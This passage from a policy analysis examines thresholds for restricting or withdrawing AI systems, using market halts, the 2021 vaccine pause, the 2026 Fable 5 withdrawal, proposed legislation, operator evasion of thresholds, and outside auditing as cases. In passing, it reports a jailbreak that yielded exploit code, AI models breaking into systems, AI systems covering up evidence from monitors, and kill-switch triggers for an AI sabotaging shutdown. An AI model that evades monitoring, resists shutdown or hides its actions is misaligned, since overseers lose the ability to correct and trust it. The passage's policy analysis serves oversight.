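Critics blamed the "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being trapped by a halt rush to sell before it begins, and so trigger it. The evidence for this is mixed. SHINE carried the view that the rule was not solely to blame, because Chinese shares were already under pressure. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, found that traders in the US tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, although ordinary panic could produce the same pattern.

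The spacing of the thresholds probably mattered as well. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the Chinese market, compared with 13 in the US. The S&P 500 closed 12% down on 16 March 2020, still short of the second US threshold. An AI rule that restricted a chatbot at 50 harm reports and withdrew it at 60 would have the same flaw as the Chinese rule, because news of the restriction could easily prompt ten more reports.

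Exchanges also have two advantages that AI operators lack. Everyone can see the index within seconds and agrees on its value, while reports of AI harm arrive late and people dispute them. And a market-wide halt stops every trader at once, while users of a suspended chatbot can switch to a competitor's, which may be less safe. O'Brien and colleagues worry that cautious companies will lose customers to less cautious ones.

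### Automatic action with a time limit

Suppose a bad update causes 500 extra harmful replies a day, and a review takes four days. If the operator waits for the review before acting, users receive 2,000 more harmful replies. If the operator rolls back the update automatically and then reviews the evidence, it prevents nearly all of them. If the alarm was false, users spend four days with the previous version.

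Automatic action would be hard to defend for withdrawal. The model rule for a consumer chatbot would produce about five needless crossings a year. If each one triggered a two-day freeze on new updates, the operator would lose about ten days of progress a year, whereas two-day withdrawals would leave users without the chatbot for those ten days. Automatic action is therefore best suited to corrections that the operator can easily undo, where the formula for weighing errors gives a low action level.

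A rule should also state what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a pause or restriction expires after two days, an operator can restore a dangerous system by leaving the review unfinished, but if it lasts until a reviewer lifts it, a slow reviewer can keep a safe system offline. Letting it expire is more reasonable for a minor restriction based on one weak signal, while keeping it in place is more reasonable after a death. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start lifting restrictions out of habit, so requiring a person's signature does not guarantee careful judgment.

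### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. After more than 6.8 million doses, they had received six reports of a rare type of blood clot in the brain with low platelet levels. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died.

No numerical rule required the pause. The agencies acted because the cases were unusual and resembled each other, and because European regulators had just linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine. They also needed to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

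Six cases in 6.8 million doses is less than one in a million, so a threshold on the overall rate of serious injury would almost certainly have missed them. A threshold for this combination of symptoms could have caught them, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. An AI regulator could face the same problem if, for example, a few users of one chatbot developed the same strange delusion.

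The pause lasted ten days. On 23 April, the CDC's advisory committee voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume use, and the agencies lifted the pause and added a warning about the clots. By then they had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million doses.

The pause seems to have damaged trust in the vaccine more than trust in the regulators. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe fell from 52% before the announcement to 37% after it. Later that month, the health research group KFF found that 46% were confident in its safety, compared with 69% for each of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Yet in an Axios-Ipsos poll, nearly nine in ten people who had heard about the pause said the agencies had acted responsibly.

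Its effect on vaccination in general is harder to determine. Daily doses in the US peaked around the time of the announcement and then declined, but by then many of the people most eager for a vaccine had received one. The polls also don't show what would have happened if the agencies had kept using the vaccine and the public had learned about the clots from the press.

### Commercial pressure and unforeseen cases

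The main argument for fixed rules is that they make it harder for commercial pressure to influence the decision. O'Brien and colleagues expect that pressure to grow as more customers build on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, but few customers depended on either by then. X's delay in restricting Grok supports the case for rules that leave less to the company's discretion.

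China's experience weakens this argument. A fixed rule protects decisions from pressure only while it stays in force, and the authorities abandoned theirs after two bad days. An AI company or regulator might also abandon a rule after it forced the withdrawal of a popular chatbot for no good reason. Rules that rarely cause needless withdrawals are therefore more likely to stay in force.

Unforeseen cases cause both misses and false alarms, and a rule can treat the two differently. It can let reviewers impose a correction even when no figure has crossed its threshold, which would cover cases like the vaccine clots, but let them cancel a required correction only if they give written reasons. This gives reviewers more freedom to protect users than to protect revenue, though they could still restrict a system for bad reasons.

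Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger for frontier models, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should serve as a first screen, combined with tests of dangerous capabilities, incident reports and a power to update the criteria. Critics of fixed rules would probably accept this, but a regulator that could rewrite the criteria during a dispute would have almost as much discretion as one with no criteria.

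### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models without any published threshold for doing so. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters against requests for help with hacking. It had given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, from using either model. The department could grant licences, but the ban took effect immediately.

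The order was aimed at only some users, but Anthropic could not limit the shutdown to them because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, and had done so by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

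Anthropic tested eight other models, including some of its own older models and a Chinese one, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), however, Mayer Brown considers that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's fears some factual basis.

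There was no published threshold for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary for this reason. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for cooperation on new models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law instead. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this law covers people who only send prompts to a model and read its answers.

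Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every company, halt nearly all new releases. It did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
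- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily people can find it

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. But the proposal does not yet set a total score that would justify withdrawal, so it is not a trigger threshold.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, it allowed approved US organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

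By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also offered the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for research. In its account, Anthropic mentions no test that Fable 5 had to pass, so outsiders can't tell how much the filter, the offers or the negotiations influenced the decision.

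The order influenced other companies too. On the day of the partial relaxation, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it received approval for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a voluntary scheme backed by such a threat amounts to licensing. The administration reportedly finished the details of the scheme in August. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published those details and that it was unclear which models the scheme covered.

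Publishing a threshold would not have required new technology or much time. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could list the technical features that concern it in an existing category of export controls. Developers would then know in advance what might lead to an order. A threshold based on severity need not describe any particular technique, which would address the government's possible objection that attackers could learn from a public list which abilities to look for.

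### Who decides, and how to appeal

After the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives, introduced a bill with published triggers, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a correction once one of four things had happened:

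- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill calls for a response in proportion to the incident. It also directs the department to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable some of its abilities, suspend it or switch to an earlier version. The goal-based trigger is very broad, since an agent that books the wrong flight might count as pursuing an unintended goal. A threshold of ten deaths is precise but high, and a chatbot linked to nine suicides would not meet it.

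The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have met any of these triggers, because researchers found it before anyone reported harm. Events during structured testing do not count either, so the Hugging Face break-in could cause the same argument under this bill as it did in California.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so a company with a strong case could still lose a week of service. That loss is reasonable if the system might be killing people, but less so if the concern is a disputed goal. A faster hearing for full withdrawals would reduce the loss without leaving a dangerous system running.

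The official who issues the order would also decide the first appeal. The vaccine pause was handled better, because an outside committee examined the evidence in a public meeting before the agencies lifted the pause. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any government restriction on a model, and perhaps to give itself the power to override one.

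Users have fewer ways to object. On 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over that month's order. Few individuals could afford to sue. People harmed by a system may also want to challenge a decision to leave it running or to restore it, but the bill gives appeal rights only to the company.

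### Conditions for resuming service

The bill does not say when an order should end. US stock exchanges resume trading after a 15-minute halt, but waiting will not repair an AI model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing the repaired model before it returns, perhaps with outside experts certifying the results. For severe cases, they list a moratorium, in which the model stays offline until an independent review approves it.

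Testing for a rare harm takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a repaired chatbot gives a certain kind of dangerous reply in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, an operator needs about 30,000 test conversations with no failures. Simulated users can generate that many conversations, but they may not behave like real people in distress. The operator can then restore the service to 1% of its users and compare their conversations with the earlier record before restoring it for everyone else.

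The level for lifting a restriction should be lower than the level for imposing it. Suppose a chatbot's rate of harmful replies is normally 0.07%, the weekly measurements have a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, and the operator imposes a restriction above 0.10%. If a poor repair leaves the true rate at 0.095%, the measured rate will still be below 0.10% in about 69% of weeks, so one week below that level is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the operator instead requires two weeks in a row below 0.08%, the poor repair has less than a 1% chance of passing in any given two-week period, while a complete repair, which returns the rate to 0.07%, has about a 71% chance.

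The condition for a model's return should also match the fault. Anthropic's filter dealt with one jailbreak. Requiring proof that no jailbreak could ever work would make little sense, since Anthropic thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible. A regulator could instead require that the model give attackers no more help than other available models do, and also set an absolute limit on that help. Without the limit, the model could return as soon as rivals became equally dangerous.

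### People who depend on the system

O'Brien and colleagues warn that suddenly withdrawing a model could itself cause deaths or serious economic losses in some industries. They recommend that operators arrange substitutes in advance, such as a less capable model or human staff, and state in customers' contracts that the model may be changed or withdrawn. An operator can also keep a list of essential customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when others lose it. Exempting them is riskier if attackers could break into their accounts, which is why the company in the leaked-model scenario withdrew its model from everyone.

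Anthropic's customers had no warning in June, but they could still use its other models. Programmers could probably manage with a weaker model for a few weeks, but people who are emotionally attached to a chatbot may not be comforted by a substitute with a different manner. OpenAI estimates that it has 1.2 million such users in a week. If a withdrawal caused a serious crisis for only 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people. An operator could reduce the danger by restricting the faulty feature first, explaining the change and directing people to human help.

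Repeated withdrawals may also change which systems people choose. At a G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that a US power to switch models off overnight would damage the economies that depended on them and the companies that made them, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Chinese developers offer cheaper models that customers can download and run themselves. Customers who switch to one no longer risk losing access through a US government order, but the developer also can't withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

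## Enforcing thresholds and preventing evasion

The operator produces most of the figures that are checked against trigger thresholds, and it loses money when a figure crosses its threshold. Suppose a chatbot earns $10 million a day, and crossing a threshold of 0.10% means withdrawing it for ten days. An employee who picks a definition that keeps the figure at 0.099% saves the company $100 million. The employee can do this without lying, because measurement involves many choices that reasonable people could make either way.

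A regulator who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the system is safe or the measure is lenient. Enforcement therefore has to cover both how the operator measures and how it responds to the result.

### Ways around a threshold

An operator can choose a measure that barely responds to the fault. If a chatbot gives most of its harmful replies late in long conversations, a measure that samples only the first ten messages will stay flat however bad those replies become. A measurement protocol set in advance makes this harder by specifying which conversations the operator samples, which version of the classifier it uses and how often clinicians check the results. An auditor can then test the protocol with simulated users. If 1,000 simulated conversations contain a dangerous reply and the operator's software flags only 300, the measure misses 70% of them. The simulated users must be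 hard to recognise, or the operator could treat them differently.

An operator can also evade a threshold by redefining the event it counts. If the rate of bad replies is 0.11% and the threshold is 0.10%, the operator could adopt a narrower definition that lowers the rate to 0.08%. To prevent this, the rule can require the operator to apply both definitions to the same weeks and adjust the threshold in proportion. The new threshold would be 0.10% × 0.08/0.11, or about 0.073%, and the system would still be above it.

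An operator that updates its system frequently can reset the baseline before a rise in harm is large enough to trigger a review. Suppose a rule requires a review when the rate of harm is 20% above the baseline. If each monthly update raises the rate by 10% and the operator resets the baseline every time, the rate more than triples in a year without triggering a review. If the operator must also compare each figure with the original baseline, the second update triggers a review, because two 10% rises compound to 21%.

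An operator can stay below a threshold by splitting one incident into several. If the threshold is 50 people harmed, the operator can report a fault that harms 120 people as three incidents of 40, one for each version of the product. Counting harmed people by root cause prevents this if someone other than the operator can see all the cases and question how the operator grouped them.

The simplest way for a company to evade a threshold is not to monitor for the events that would trigger it. A company can also fail to monitor by accident, and outsiders can't easily tell which has happened. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed earlier. During such a gap, a low count of dangerous requests is weak evidence of how many there were.

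A company can miss serious incidents if its search leaves out some transcripts, as happened when Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as severe.

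The fourth incident was found only because Anthropic still had the logs seven months later and was preparing to show them to an outsider. A policy of deleting logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. Random checks would not have helped much. If each of the four incidents had filled a single transcript, an auditor who read 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had about a one-in-12,000 chance of seeing any of them. When incidents are this rare, a report that none occurred means little unless the operator also states how many transcripts it searched and how, and an auditor needs to test that search method.

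Logs are good evidence only if nobody, including the AI system, can alter them. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and urged companies to treat monitoring tools as critical to security. One precaution is to copy logs immediately to a store that neither the model nor the product team can edit.

### Whistleblowers

An auditor may see that an operator changed a definition but not learn why. An employee who attended the meeting where the change was decided might know, so protecting whistleblowers is a useful check on all of these methods.

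SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that a colleague has reset a baseline may therefore have no protection. The EU's anonymous whistleblower tool is open to more people, including contractors, and lets them answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security.

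Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. A threshold rule could prevent such disputes by stating what staff may share with an auditor.

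Checks like these can make evasion harder even at a company with a poor safety culture. Most evasion takes several people's cooperation, and each check increases the number who must cooperate. Such a company can still find it difficult to keep two sets of figures secret from its auditor, its regulator and its own engineers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game a rule will always find a way, so rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture.

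### What companies have promised

Most of the thresholds companies have adopted appear in their safety frameworks, where they explain how they will manage severe risks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% (no evidence) to 100% (the highest standard).

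| Criterion | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Overall | From 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18% |
| Quantitative thresholds for risk indicators | Eight scored 10% or less |
| Quantitative thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10% |
| Commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | Four scored 50% and eight scored 25% or less |
| Process for finding new kinds of risk after release | Nine scored 10% or less |
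| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All scored 0% |

At most four companies had defined the level of risk that would require action much more precisely than phrases such as "meaningful uplift" do. OpenAI gave one of the clearest figures for AI that improves itself, setting the threshold at a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

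The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks also included clauses that let each company judge its safeguards against other developers' practices, so the standard could change with what competitors did. If one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has, the rival can cite that as a reason to relax further, without either company breaking its own rules.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and they scored the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The frameworks mostly concern dangerous capabilities, so a high score would not show that a company counts harm reports well. Still, a company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median,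 so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

Anthropic, the highest scorer, has since replaced its framework with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in early 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. It does promise a risk report every three to six months. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, objects that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that risks are under control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

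Amodei's argument has some merit, because a threshold written two years ago may measure the wrong thing today. But a company isn't really bound by a threshold it can loosen on the day it crosses it. It would help if tighter thresholds took effect at once, and looser ones only after, say, 90 days and a published explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell this from sensible revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does have a section on changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

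### Who should set the levels

Experts in the Oxford survey opposed leaving thresholds to companies alone and, less strongly, to governments alone. Standards bodies and the people affected by AI systems are the other main candidates.

Companies know their systems best and can revise a threshold within days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour yet, and that reports under SB 53 will give lawmakers the information to write better rules. This is a good argument for letting companies set the first thresholds, but a weaker one for letting them do so permanently, because after more than a year of writing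 their own thresholds, most of the twelve companies had produced very few numbers.

A regulator can apply one threshold to every company and has no product to protect. But it has less data and fewer engineers than the companies do, and it faces political pressure. The US government's order against Fable 5 showed that a government can act quickly without a published threshold.

Standards bodies are better suited to defining measures than to setting threshold levels. Clinicians and engineers can agree on what counts as a bad reply to someone in crisis and how to sample such replies, which would make companies' figures comparable. But how many bad replies are too many is not a technical question, and large companies can afford to send more staff to the meetings than a patients' charity can.

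The people affected bear the consequences of harm that goes undetected, so they have the strongest claim to a say in how much lost service a given reduction in harm would justify. They may disagree, however. Parents who have lost a child may want a very low threshold, while other users may fear losing a chatbot that helps them. A panel drawn from both groups could advise on this tradeoff even if its members could not evaluate a classifier.

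A standards body could define the measure, and a regulator could set the threshold after consulting affected groups and companies. Each company could then adopt a stricter threshold, but not a looser one.

### Penalties and powers

California and the EU can both punish developers of the most capable models, but their powers differ greatly.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
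|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Power over the model | None | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Apparently no fines | Requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |

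The chatbot company that earns $10 million a day earns the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation in less than two and a half hours. If it can avoid a withdrawal that would cost $100 million by hiding that it crossed a threshold, that fine alone won't deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine, based on the company's annual turnover of $3.65 billion, would be about $110 million. That would deter the company only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 91%. Lawsuits, lost customers and a later order to withdraw the product anyway would make concealment more expensive. Even so, better detection would probably deter concealment more than slightly larger fines would.

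The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law's weak point is detecting violations. ARI points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 also gives large developers a reason to leave numerical thresholds out of their frameworks, unless the state sets a minimum level of detail. Developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them for violating it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company could clearly violate "we will restrict the model if more than 0.1% of replies are dangerous" but could hardly violate "we may consider restrictions as appropriate."

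In the EU, the power to restrict a model may matter more than the fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. He also said that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a one-off penalty.

The EU can also get evidence from companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model. These companies can complain to the Commission if they suspect that the developer has broken its duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. They see many faults and understand them better than most users do, but they depend on the developer and can't complain anonymously, so they may keep quiet.

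### Proposals for stronger reporting rules

The Hugging Face break-in persuaded several people involved with SB 53 that the law was too narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake. OpenAI now wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

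A broader set of changes appears in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026. GovAI, a research organisation, observes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that lawmakers:

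- extend compulsory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out and share the lessons across the industry

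Several of these would prevent the forms of evasion described above. Rules on preserving data would have mattered in the Anthropic case, where the evidence was seven months old. Tracing actions to agents would make it harder to split incidents, because a regulator could see that ten intrusions on ten websites came from the same agent. But "sufficiently serious" still needs a definition. Without one, the developer and the regulator could repeat California's argument about deception and catastrophic risk each time they decided whether to investigate.

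*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, takes a more patient view of the law. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, and his colleagues write that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 addresses this by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check it. On this view, the law mainly produces information to guide later rules.

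How well that works depends on decisions California is still making, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. The level of detail matters most for thresholds, because requiring detail would remove the advantage of vague promises. The report also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California proposed further legislation on 18 November, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

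Few people have the skills to do this work, and they move between the organisations involved. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

### What outside reviewers can verify

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a reviewer's conclusions depend on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

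With this access, they could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they could not check the report against the company's raw logs, so they had no direct way to find an incident that Anthropic had overlooked or left out.

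METR had more data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. This time the question involved an early warning threshold for how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic described the speed-up from AI in its public report as large but less than twofold. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

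Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If a rule looks only at the central estimate, a company near the threshold can stay below it by slightly changing its method. A stricter rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole range lay below it. The company would then gain nothing by slightly lowering its central estimate and would have a reason to measure more precisely. However, this rule would cause more false alarms whenever the data were poor.

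METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore couldn't see all the reasons for those conclusions and had to trust METR, which had earlier been in a similar position with Anthropic.

Reviewers can also test the monitoring itself. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and a METR employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies. Such tests are especially useful for thresholds because they can reveal a blind spot before any harm goes undetected.

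Access has since improved. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk staff have, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some information, such as customer data. METR may tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

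Six people can examine only part of a large company's work, according to Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who contrasted them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR's independence is disputed. It takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but it relies on them for access to models and employs some of their former staff, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. The arrangement is also voluntary, whereas a legal right of access would protect a reviewer who reached unwelcome conclusions.

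### When penalties discourage reporting

Heavy penalties can make companies hide the incidents that a threshold is supposed to count. Suppose reporting an incident exposes a company to $5 million in fines and lawsuits, and an unreported incident has a 20% chance of coming out. Staying silent is cheaper on average unless the total penalty for concealment is more than $25 million. If the law reduced the cost of an honest report to $100,000, a penalty of just over $500,000 would be enough, which is within SB 53's limit.

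IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith. A developer that withheld reports could then lose money even if the law set no fine, but someone would still have to detect that it had withheld them.

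A safe harbour could give companies immunity for careless work if they report it promptly. To prevent this, it could reduce fines for prompt and complete reports but leave injured people free to sue and exclude companies that let the same fault happen again. GovAI's proposal to check that developers carry out repairs would help enforce that exclusion.

A safe harbour from fines also doesn't protect a company from the larger loss of having to withdraw its product. If one more report would force a withdrawal that costs the company $100 million, avoiding a few million dollars in fines won't persuade it to send the report. This is another reason to respond to a crossed threshold with a review first. The company then loses little by reporting early, and the regulator can reserve withdrawal for cases in which the review confirms a serious fault.

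Another approach is to have one body learn from incidents and another penalize companies for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, compares reporting systems run by regulators with those run by agencies without regulatory powers. A company might be more candid with an agency that can't fine it. But that agency couldn't order a correction either, so it would need permission to alert the regulator when the combined reports crossed a threshold.

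### Auditing without reading everyone's conversations

An auditor checking a chatbot's rate of harmful replies would ideally read the conversations. But these can contain some of the most private things people write, and the people in crisis whom the threshold protects have the most to lose from exposure. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes user data from what staff may share. The exclusion is reasonable, but it prevents even the best-placed outside reviewers from directly confirming how Claude treats its most vulnerable users.

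A random sample of 200 replies can be enough for an auditor to test an operator's claim about its error rate. Suppose an operator claims that 2% of its replies to people in crisis are bad, but the true figure is 6%. The auditor would expect about 12 bad replies in the sample, rather than the 4 expected at a 2% rate. If the auditor challenged the claim whenever the sample contained 8 or more bad replies, it would catch this false claim about 92% of the time and wrongly challenge an operator whose true rate was 2% about 5% of the time. To protect privacy, the operator could first remove names and places, and clinicians bound by confidentiality could read the replies. The auditor must choose the sample, because the operator could leave out the worst replies.

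This works for a harm that affects a few per cent of a known group, but not for one that affects one user in 100,000. For rarer harms, the auditor can write a search program that runs on the operator's computers and returns only totals. Small totals need careful handling because a count of one in a small town could identify someone.

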